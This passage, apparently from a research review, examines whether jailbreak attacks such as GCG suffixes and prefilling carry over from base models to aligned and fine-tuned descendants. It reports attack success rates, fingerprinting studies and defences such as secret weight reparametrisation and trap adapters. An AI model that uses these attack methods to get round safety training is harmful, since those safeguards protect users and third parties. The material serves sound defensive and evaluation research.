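The same shortcut works through prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the aligned model's answer. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues trace this to gaps in the training. People who write example responses don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so that continuation is rarely penalized.

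To fill that gap, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Half the time, the response was only the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
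| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, the 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varying the sampler settings, the 330 instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, which closely resemble the new examples. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, so a suffix can probably exploit more than the opening words of the response.

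Fine-tuning attacks also seem to work mainly by changing the model's predictions for the opening tokens of its answer. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues limited how much training could change the predictions for the first five tokens, a full run of similar fine-tuning left the ASR at 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

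### Deeper alignment in newer models

Developers can make alignment less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with a staged version of DPO and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO, and the gain was almost as large between tokens 20 and 100 as overall. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first words.

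Even where behaviour is shallow, a model may still detect harmful content internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat template's marker for the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal activity at the marker separated harmful from harmless content far better than its activity at the words of the answer. This separation improved as the answer went on, but the model did not use the information to stop.

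*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and warns that prefilling also remains a safety risk in services that let users set the start of a response. The three safest open models it tested were all reasoning models.

### Base models that already refuse

A base model has had no separate refusal training, but it can still refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

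One explanation is that recent pretraining data contains text from chatbots. Several commenters on the post also questioned whether these were pure base models, since Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data and Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. Neither explanation fits LLaMA 1 well, because its data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and often included a claim that it did not understand the task or could not do it.

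The prompt also greatly affects how often a base model refuses. According to one comment, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". With a system prompt describing a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again incompetent. A base model predicts what the character in the text would write, and an assistant character would often decline harmful requests.

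Newer base models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three of them. The Qwen model refused 97.5%, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. Some researchers now build refusal into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut the base model's attack success rate on one jailbreak test from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% with a variant.

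### Whether alignment reuses the base model's refusal

If alignment only strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, an attack that defeated the mechanism in the base model might also defeat it in the aligned one. Researchers study this using the refusal direction, which is the average of a model's internal activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

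Kissane and colleagues extracted a direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then applied each one to the base model. Either direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had reinforced an existing mechanism.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seem to disagree. In four model families, including the same Qwen and Gemma models, they found that the refusal direction differed between the base and aligned versions. The aligned model's direction worked on the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect on the aligned one.

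The two sets of results are mostly consistent, because Kissane and colleagues' main tests also applied directions from the chat model to the base model. In the one reverse test they describe, they removed LLaMA 1's refusal direction from its chat version, Vicuna, and Vicuna still refused. This reverse test, from base to aligned, is the relevant kind for whether aligned models inherit attacks, and its result counts against inheritance.

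Other parts of the model change much less. Du and colleagues swapped activations between true and false statements to locate where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts. The patterns for the base and aligned versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The direction that separates true from false statements was also very similar in both, and researchers could transfer it from the base model to the aligned one.

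How far the refusal direction moves depends on the training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning that included written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 2,000 existing jailbreak prompts.

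| Model | Base (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Fine-tuning with reasoning (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |

Plain fine-tuning left Llama almost as vulnerable to these prompts as before, while ORPO removed most of Gemma's vulnerability. The ORPO models were also trained on different prompts, apparently all related to safety, so ORPO may not be the only cause of the reduction. The success rates don't show whether the prompts that worked on an aligned model were the same ones that had worked on its base model.

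### Weaknesses that follow the base model

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide the best evidence that a base model affects which jailbreaks will work after alignment. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They aligned each base model twice, with the same examples in a different order, and gave each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the two models' non-refusal rates on each prompt matched.

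| What the two aligned models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

All the models received the same safety training, so the drop from 0.984 to 0.811 must come from differences between the base models. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and data order, gave a correlation of only 0.844. Small computational differences during training were enough to produce a model with different weaknesses.

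Sharing a base model has an effect large enough to matter to an attacker. In 67% of pairs with the same base model, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates was the most effective on both models, compared with only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. The automated judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed a similar gap.

This is strong but limited evidence of inheritance. Chang and colleagues did not try the prompts on the base models, so the weaknesses may show up only after safety training. Two aligned copies might also be less alike if their developers had used different safety data. Models that shared only their architecture and safety training still had a correlation of 0.779, so much of the pattern does not come from a shared base.

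### Safety adapters moved from base to aligned

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on about 18,000 synthetic documents, a mix of advice and stories that illustrated the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. To remove changes that came only from the style of the text, they subtracted the effect of a second adapter trained on similar documents without the ethical content.

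The adapters were trained on base models and attached to the aligned versions with no further training. On Qwen3.5 4B, they cut the success rate of one known jailbreak from 56% to below 2%. Attacks spread over several messages were harder to stop. The most effective of these succeeded 99% of the time without the adapters, which lowered that rate by only 16 to 34 percentage points.

Lowet and Kurzeja then trained adapters directly on the aligned models and found only "marginal and inconsistent" differences from the adapters trained on the base model. Both kinds of adapter gave similar protection against single-message attacks. The adapters trained on the base model often did less damage to other abilities, but those trained on the aligned model seemed better against attacks spread over several messages.

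An adapter alters particular internal computations, so its transfer implies that those computations still do roughly the same job after alignment. This makes it more plausible that an attack could transfer too. But an adapter changes the model at every token, which an attacker who controls only the prompt can't do. The adapter's transfer doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because what transfers may be something other than refusal. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a related intervention on the same documents, and it used internal directions almost unrelated to the refusal direction.

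### Models with more reinforcement learning

Limited evidence suggests that heavier reinforcement learning does not leave less of the base model in place. Developers now use far more of it than they did for Llama 2, and Qwen3.5's developers report using it extensively, yet the adapters still worked on Qwen3.5.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 32B with versions trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The predictions were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of token positions with one method, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed the predictions, it mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model.

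The changes were largest at the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. The model was already confident at most of the positions that stayed the same. In a strong loop, the next token is almost certain, so this kind of training might well leave that prediction unchanged, although the less conservative method changed some confident predictions.

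These models were trained on mathematics, and reinforcement learning aimed at safety could change different things. Outsiders also can't make the same comparison for the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### A suffix with no refusal to overcome

A base model may be a poor place to search for jailbreaks even though it shares mechanisms with the aligned model. When a GCG search tries to make an agreeing opening more likely, the main obstacle on an aligned model is refusal. On a base model, the obstacle is often another kind of continuation, such as repeating the question or adding more questions, which Lin and colleagues list among the typical failures of base models. A suffix could succeed on the base model by making those continuations less likely and still do nothing to weaken a refusal on the aligned one.

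Even a suffix that favours agreement over refusal may be too weak to work on the aligned model. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the base model's score for an agreeing first token is 1 higher than its score for a refusing one. A suffix that adds 3 to this gap makes agreement about 55 times as likely as refusal. If alignment shifts the gap by 7 in favour of refusal and the suffix still adds 3, refusal is about 20 times as likely as agreement. A search on the aligned model would have continued until agreement was at least as likely as refusal.

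Shallow alignment changes a model most in the opening words of its response. If a suffix gets the aligned model past those words, the model is likely to continue much as the base model would. But the suffix has to work on the opening words first, and that is where a suffix found on the base model is least likely to carry over.

The argument is weaker for base models that refuse often, such as the Qwen model that refused 97.5% of requests, because a search on them would have to overcome some refusal. That refusal might still differ from the aligned model's, since Du and colleagues found that a base model's refusal direction has little effect on the aligned version.

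Cycles avoid most of this difficulty, because a search on the base model looks for the same failure that the attacker wants in the target. Also, once a loop is under way, it is well past the opening tokens, and the two models' predictions tend to be closest at these later positions. Getting the aligned model to start repeating is harder, which may help explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct needed so many more copies of a cycle than its base version did.

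## Controlled tests from a parent model to its descendants

To test whether a weakness passes from a parent model to its descendants, researchers can find a prompt that works on the parent and try it unchanged on its descendants and on models with other parents. If the prompt works more often on the descendants, they probably inherited the weakness. The few published tests that start from an unaligned base model mostly look for odd answers instead of harmful ones. Most tests with harmful requests start from a model its developer has already aligned.

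### A jailbreak search on a base model

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, searched for jailbreak prompts on LLaDA-Base, a true base model, and tried some of them on LLaDA-Instruct, its aligned version, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It starts with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, rather than one after another, so a token can depend on those after it as well as those before it.

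The paper reports only that the attacks were "overwhelmingly unsuccessful" on LLaDA-Instruct, without giving a success rate or the number of attempts. Because of this and because LLaDA-Instruct was slow to run, all the final experiments were run on LLaDA-Base.

This failure is weak evidence against inheritance, because the suffixes rarely worked on LLaDA-Base either, so there was little to transfer. The search tried only about 1,900 candidate suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in the GCG runs of Tan and colleagues. The score that guided the search was also unreliable, partly because a diffusion model's score is estimated from random samples. In one printed set of ten versions of a request, the only version that drew a harmful answer had the third-worst score.

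Changing a few tokens of the request itself worked better on LLaDA-Base than adding a suffix. But the changes sometimes altered what the request meant. The researchers also checked up to 125 versions of each request, so some successes may have been luck.

LLaDA-Base refused some harmful requests even before any attack. It gave no harmful answer to 93.65% of the AdvBench requests, although Neyroud and Corley counted even nonsense and repetition as refusals. Several of the outputs they print are real refusals that begin with an apology, so a stronger search for jailbreaks on this model would be a reasonable test of whether they carry over from a base model to its aligned version.

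### Fingerprints as a test of inheritance

Research on model ownership provides better evidence. A developer may publish a model's weights under a licence that restricts their use, but another firm can ignore the licence, fine-tune the model and sell access to it. Outsiders then see only the model's answers. To identify such a model, researchers look for prompts, called fingerprints, that make the original model give a peculiar answer, and then try them on the suspected model.

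A fingerprint is useful only if it works on the original model's descendants and fails on other models, so researchers have to test both groups. Hammouri and colleagues did not make this comparison for their token cycles. Fingerprints also avoid some problems of measuring jailbreaks. Researchers choose in advance a wrong answer that other models would almost never give, so the baseline is close to zero, and they only have to check for that answer instead of judging how harmful a reply is.

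In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made fingerprints for two true base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They wrote 50 easy questions and chose a wrong answer to each, such as that the sun rises in the north. For each question, they used a search similar to GCG to look for a 32-token nonsense prefix that would lead the model to the wrong answer. They restricted the search to word fragments and excluded the answer's key word so that the prefix would not suggest the answer.

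The researchers then tested eight descendants of each base model and eight unrelated models. The descendants included models adapted to Japanese, Spanish and medicine, and some trained with RLHF or a similar method based on AI feedback. Descendants of Llama 2 gave the chosen wrong answers 18% to 58% of the time and descendants of Mistral 14% to 32%, while no unrelated model gave them more than 4% of the time.

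In each family, the official aligned version had the lowest rate. Llama 2 7B Chat gave 9 of the 50 wrong answers, while the Llama 2 base model gave at least 46. Mistral 7B Instruct gave 7, and an unrelated model gave at most 2. Official alignment therefore removed most of these weaknesses, but not all. Jin and colleagues suggest that the original developers have the resources to fine-tune much more intensively than anyone else.

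The chat template probably explains little of this drop. On the Llama 2 base model, the success rate stayed between 92% and 98% under six different templates, although Llama 2 Chat's own template was not among them. The search used two templates at once to achieve this. Prompts found with ARCA, using only one template, succeeded 94% of the time with a similar template but only 54% to 70% of the time with others. *ProFLingo* therefore better shows the effect of the change in weights than the comparison of Llama 3 8B with its aligned version, where the surrounding text changed too.

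Prompts can transfer without a shared weakness. When Jin and colleagues used GCG without restricting the tokens, the prompts worked about as often on Llama 2's descendants, but they also worked up to 16% of the time on unrelated models. The researchers attribute this to the prompts' meaning, since an opening that hints at the wrong answer can mislead any model able to interpret it.

A negative result is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because a commercial model that gives none of the expected answers could still be a descendant. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that fingerprints found by such searches look unnatural, so a company can easily filter them out.

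### How quickly fingerprints fade

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B themselves on up to 240,000 examples, with settings meant to change the model a lot. The success rate fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the lowest recorded rate was 24%, still six times the highest rate for an unrelated model. Some prompts seem to rely on details of the model that almost any training disturbs, and others on features that survive much more training.

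Much longer training can remove nearly all of the transfer. Code Llama reportedly began as Llama 2 and was then trained on more than 500 billion further tokens. It gave only 3 of the 50 wrong answers.

Two other models help show whether shared weights are necessary. Llama 2 13B has the same developer as Llama 2 7B and had similar training, but its weights are different. It gave 10% of the wrong answers, fewer than any of the eight descendants. Mistral 7B v0.2 gave 70%, more than any descendant of the original Mistral 7B. Jin and colleagues do not class it as a descendant, but they suggest that the two versions had similar structures, training or data.

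The match is ordinary inheritance if v0.2 started from the earlier version's weights. If Mistral trained v0.2 separately, then similar training can produce weaknesses that match as closely as inherited ones. The experiment by Chang and colleagues makes inheritance more plausible, since models trained separately on the same data had much less similar weaknesses than models with the same base.

### Wrong answers and jailbreaks

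Fingerprints probably carry over from base models to aligned ones more easily than jailbreaks do. Refusal training has nothing to do with nonsense placed before a question about the sun, and a fingerprint search on the base model already has to overcome the model's preference for the correct answer, which is much the same in the aligned model. A jailbreak search on a base model may meet no refusals, so the prompts it finds may not overcome the aligned model's refusals.

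Fingerprints are a demanding test in one respect, because Jin and colleagues counted a success only if the reply began with the wrong answer, and alignment changes a model's predictions most at the start of a reply. Still, 14% to 18% of the prompts found on the base models worked on the official aligned versions.

Triggering a token cycle, like eliciting a wrong answer about the sunrise, doesn't require overcoming a refusal. But alignment teaches models to stop generating, so a cycle may be harder to trigger than a wrong answer. The 18% for Llama 2 and the 14% for Mistral don't directly estimate how many cycles would still work after alignment.

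### Which kinds of training remove a fingerprint

In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ProFLingo's questions to compare different kinds of further training. Their source model was also the base version of Llama 2 7B. They first searched for fingerprints on that model alone, then ran another search that added a pruned relative (a Llama 2 model with parts removed) and a second chat template. The table shows the share of fingerprints that produced the chosen answer.

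| Model tested | Search on the base model alone (%) | Search with a pruned relative and two templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 78 | 98 |
| Vicuna (conversation) | 14 | 56 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 30 | 58 |
| Chinese-language model | 8 | 60 |
| Finance model | 2 | 16 |
| Code model | 0 | 12 |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2 | 4 |
| Model trained with DPO | 34 | 82 |
| Two models trained with PPO | 80 and 84 | 96 and 96 |

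Fine-tuning for finance or code removed nearly all the fingerprints found on the base model alone. Mathematics training removed nearly all of them in Llemma but left 30% in WizardMath. DPO removed more than half. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, removed none overall.

RLHF does not always preserve such weaknesses. Only 18% of the *ProFLingo* prompts worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, which went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. The amount and content of the training probably matter at least as much as the method. Even changes that teach a model nothing can remove fingerprints. Randomly pruning 10% of Llama 2 7B cut the success rate from 78% to 20%, so a lost fingerprint does not mean that training specifically repaired a weakness.

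The broader search also reversed many apparent losses. On the Chinese-language model, it raised the success rate from 8% to 60%, although neither that model nor its parent had changed. The prompts from the simpler search were fitted too closely to details of the base model. On models from other families, the average success rate rose only from 0.3% to 3.5%, with a maximum of 8%, so most of the improvement was specific to relatives of Llama 2.

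It is risky to treat one failed transfer as proof that alignment has removed a weakness, because the transfer rate can depend on how the prompts were found. In *ProFLingo*, 58% of prompts worked on Vicuna. In *SRAF*, only 14% of prompts from the simpler search worked on it, compared with 56% from the broader search.

The similarity of two models' weights is a poor guide to whether a prompt found on one will work on the other. By Wang and colleagues' measure, WizardMath's weights are almost identical to the base model's, yet 70% of the simpler fingerprints failed on it. The pruned model was much less similar, at about 0.6 on a scale where identical weights score 1, but prompts carried over better when the search included it than when the search included WizardMath.

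Surrounding text can affect a prompt's success as much as further training does. When Wang and colleagues added various system prompts, the success rate of the simpler fingerprints fell from 78% to between 18% and 48%, while the rate for fingerprints found with the broader search stayed between 72% and 96%. A researcher who changes both the weights and the system prompt could therefore attribute a failure to alignment when the system prompt caused it.

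However, fine-tuning does not erase every unusual response. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted fingerprints by editing a model's weights so that certain short phrases produced chosen answers. After three passes of fine-tuning on 15,000 to 52,000 examples, 94% to 100% of the fingerprints still worked. The editing was meant to make these associations strong, whereas prompts found by searching exploit accidents of training, many of which seem easier to disturb.

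### From aligned releases to their descendants

For jailbreaks, the largest controlled test is by Tan and colleagues, but all eight of its source models were aligned releases. The researchers made five descendants of each model by fine-tuning it separately on two general instruction sets, two coding sets and a set of mathematics problems. The training was light, with a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Without an attack, both parents and descendants complied with almost none of the AdvBench requests, so fine-tuning had left refusal largely in place. The researchers tested whether the same suffixes would defeat it.

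Tan and colleagues ran GCG on each parent for 100 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on its five descendants. For comparison, they ran GCG directly on the descendants (a white-box attack). They also tried suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna together. The table gives the average transfer success rate (TSR) for each parent's descendants.

| Parent of the targets | GCG on the parent (%) | GCG on the targets themselves (%) | GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna (%) |
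|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.4 | 47.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 9.4 | 29.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.4 | 34.8 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 17.2 | 43.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 17.8 | 48.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 30.0 | 59.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B (aligned version) | 24.4 | 65.0 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | 39.6 | 70.2 | 21.8 |

Prompts from the parent had an average TSR of about 22%, compared with 50% for a direct attack. An attacker with only the public release would therefore have succeeded a little less than half as often. The gap was similar on two other sets of harmful requests.

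GCG's failures on the parents also lower the 22% figure. If GCG succeeded about as often on the parents as on their descendants, roughly 44% of the suffixes that worked on a parent also worked on a descendant.

Tan and colleagues also exchanged GCG prompts among the eight families, and prompts from a model's own parent transferred significantly better than prompts from unrelated models. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern. On descendants of the seven parents other than Llama 2 7B Chat, suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna had an average TSR of 9%, compared with 22% for suffixes from the descendants' own parents. The parent's suffixes did worse only on DeepSeek's descendants, by less than two points. Suffixes from the 7B version of Llama 2 almost never worked on descendants of the 13B version, which suggests that a common developer and similar training are not enough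 without shared weights.

On descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, suffixes built on two models worked much better than those built on the parent alone, and nearly as well as a direct attack. Vicuna is also a fine-tuned Llama 2, so this resembles the finding in *SRAF* that searching across related models produces prompts that keep working after further training.

### Predicting which prompts will transfer

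Tan and colleagues next tested whether they could predict which prompts would transfer from the parent's internal activations. They recorded the parent's activations for each prompt and used them to train a probe, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two groups. They trained the probe on results from four descendants and tested it on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the probe was right about 75% of the time from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. This held even when the fifth descendant was the mathematics model and the other four had been trained on different material.

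The five descendants therefore share weaknesses that are partly visible in the parent before any fine-tuning. But the probe may have had an easier task than predicting transfer. The paper's overview describes the probe's inputs as prompts that had succeeded on the parent, yet the labels also cover prompts that failed there, counting them as not transferring. If the data included such prompts, part of the 75% came from recognizing that they had failed on the parent.

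A new attack guided by the probe's signal then raised the average TSR to between 62.6% and 89.0%. With this stronger attack, parentage made less difference. Prompts from an unrelated release often worked more than 60% of the time, and prompts from Qwen 7B Chat worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. A high success rate on descendants therefore does not by itself show inheritance, because a strong attack may work on many models whatever their origin.

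The stronger attack also worked after other kinds of further training. On descendants that had gone through RLHF as well as fine-tuning, its TSR was 54% to 76%, which was 5 to 13 points lower than without RLHF. This RLHF further trained models that could already refuse, and was not the first alignment of a base model. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes made little difference. On descendants of two 70B models, the TSR was 52% to 64%, but the researchers had fine-tuned these only through small adapters.

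Suffixes can also carry over to a target trained in a different way. *RouteHijack* (2026) tested this with models that use only some of their subnetworks for each token. It reports that a suffix from a Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate on that model's reasoning version from 0.6% to 27.8%.

### A defence for companies that fine-tune public models

If descendants inherit weaknesses from a public release, a company might protect its model by fine-tuning a version of the release that attackers do not have. Tan and colleagues tested a way to make one. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders units inside the release's layers and scales some weights up and matching weights down. These changes cancel out, so the altered model should give the same answers as the original.

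On descendants of four releases, this cut the stronger attack's TSR from 67.2–89.0% to 18.2–31.2%, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. None of the six existing defences compared brought it below 47%. A filter for unnatural text had no effect because the prompts read fairly naturally.

Tan and colleagues' explanation for this success seems incomplete. They argue that the altered model represents information differently internally, which stops its fine-tuned version from inheriting the public model's weaknesses. But an attacker sends only text, and before fine-tuning, the altered model should respond to any text exactly as the public one does. It therefore starts with the same weaknesses, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning.

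Reordering the units should not matter there either, since each unit would receive the same updates in its new position. Scaling could matter, because a same-sized update changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. The defence may therefore work by making fine-tuning change the model's behaviour more, or in different places. Researchers could check this by comparing how far each fine-tuned model's predictions move from the public release's, with and without the alteration.

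### An adapter trained to trap attackers

Another test seems to contradict these results. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found suffixes on three models and tried them on the same models with a small adapter attached. All three original models were aligned releases (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Vicuna 13B), although the researchers call them "base" models. Suffixes from an attack designed for transfer succeeded on 38% to 89% of requests on the original models, but on none on the adapted versions. The researchers conclude that suffixes hardly transfer between a model and its adapted version.

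That conclusion is too broad, because the adapter was itself the defence. Du, Fang and colleagues had trained it to steer suffix searches towards suffixes that look promising but do not work, or that contain rare marker tokens the defender can recognize. They did not test an adapter trained for an ordinary task. Tan and colleagues did, and their stronger attack had a TSR of 66% to 85% on those descendants. The zero in *TrapSuffix* is evidence that training aimed at suffix attacks can stop a descendant from inheriting its parent's vulnerability, at least for the suffixes tested.

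The success rate in *TrapSuffix* also excludes jailbreaks that contain a marker. When the researchers ran the transfer attack directly on the protected models, it produced 91 successful jailbreaks, but all contained markers and so counted as failures. This exclusion probably matters little for suffixes from the unprotected models, which the adapter had not steered towards the markers, but it undermines the paper's claim that suffixes found on a protected model consistently fail on that model.

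The table groups the main results by whether the source was an unaligned base model or an aligned release. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies measured different kinds of success.

| Study | Source | Further training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyroud and Corley | Base: LLaDA-Base | Official instruction tuning | Harmful answers | Almost all attacks failed; no rate given |
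| Jin and colleagues | Base: Llama 2 7B | Official chat training, including RLHF | Chosen wrong answers | 18%; unrelated models at most 4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Base: Llama 2 7B | Seven other kinds of fine-tuning | Chosen wrong answers | 36% to 58%; unrelated models at most 4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Base: Mistral 7B | Official instruction tuning | Chosen wrong answers | 14%; unrelated models at most 4% |
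| Jin and colleagues | Base: Mistral 7B | Seven other kinds of fine-tuning | Chosen wrong answers | 20% to 32%; unrelated models at most 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Base: Llama 2 7B | Finance, code or mathematics | Chosen wrong answers, simpler search | 0% to 2%, but 30% for WizardMath |
| Wang and colleagues | Base: Llama 2 7B | DPO | Chosen wrong answers, simpler search | 34% |
| Wang and colleagues | Base: Llama 2 7B | PPO | Chosen wrong answers, simpler search | 80% and 84% |
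| Tan and colleagues | Aligned: eight chat models | Light fine-tuning on ordinary tasks | TSR with plain GCG | 9.4% to 39.6%; direct attack 29.6% to 70.2% |
| Du, Fang and colleagues | Aligned: three chat models | Adapter trained to block suffix attacks | ASR, leaving out traceable suffixes | 0% |

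## Tests across separately trained model families

When a suffix works on two separately trained models, neither inherited the weakness from the other's weights. The main tests of such transfer start from chat models instead of base models, but they still show how much an attack's success depends on how the target's developer aligned it.

### The claim from 2023

Zou and colleagues made the best-known claim about transfer. They used GCG to find two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together, using 25 harmful requests for each suffix. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent the resulting prompts to the commercial models of the time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on each model.

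| Prompt | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 1 (%) | Claude 2 (%) | PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The researchers also published harmful answers from the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. All of these figures are for models that the companies have long since replaced.

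The last row uses the most lenient measure, under which an attack succeeds if any of four suffixes works. The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per suffix and needed only one to comply, so the 66% is the best of up to 32 answers.

Success rates on some open models also overstate how well the suffixes transferred. The suffixes worked almost every time on Pythia 12B, but so did asking the model to start with an agreeable phrase. Pythia is a base model, so there was little refusal for the suffixes to overcome.

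Zou and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 might be especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and in image recognition, attacks transfer well between a model and an imitation of it. Later results make this explanation less necessary, because GPT-3.5 seems to have been an easy target for suffixes from many sources. Yang and colleagues ran a slightly modified GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, neither of which is an imitation of ChatGPT, and the prompts worked on a later version of GPT-3.5 about half the time. Vicuna's training also can't explain why the success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the search included Guanaco.

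A longer search did not always improve transfer. In one 500-step run, transfer to commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, which suggests that the suffix had overfit to its source models.

Zou and colleagues cite an earlier result that started from a base model, GPT-2. About half of the three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write toxic text also worked on davinci-002, a larger model from the same developer. Like fingerprinting prompts, these prompts did not have to overcome a refusal.

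### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of their earlier study. The developers of six had used preference optimization for safety: two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Gemma and two versions of Starling. The other seven, including Vicuna, Koala and MPT 7B Chat, had no such training.

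The researchers took three groups of source models from Zou and colleagues, ran the search three times on each and used Llama Guard as the judge. Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the groups had some success on MPT 7B Chat, and those from Vicuna alone had some on Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B. On all six preference-optimized models, the average change in attack success rate was close to zero. Prompts from two other search methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as unevenly.

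Suffixes found on the preference-optimized models themselves also did not transfer reliably between Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat, in either direction. The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence against transfer, because suffixes found on the 13B model raised even its own attack success rate by only 4 points on average. The failure from 7B to 13B is stronger evidence, because GCG sometimes succeeded on the 7B model. It also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna almost never worked on descendants of the 13B model.

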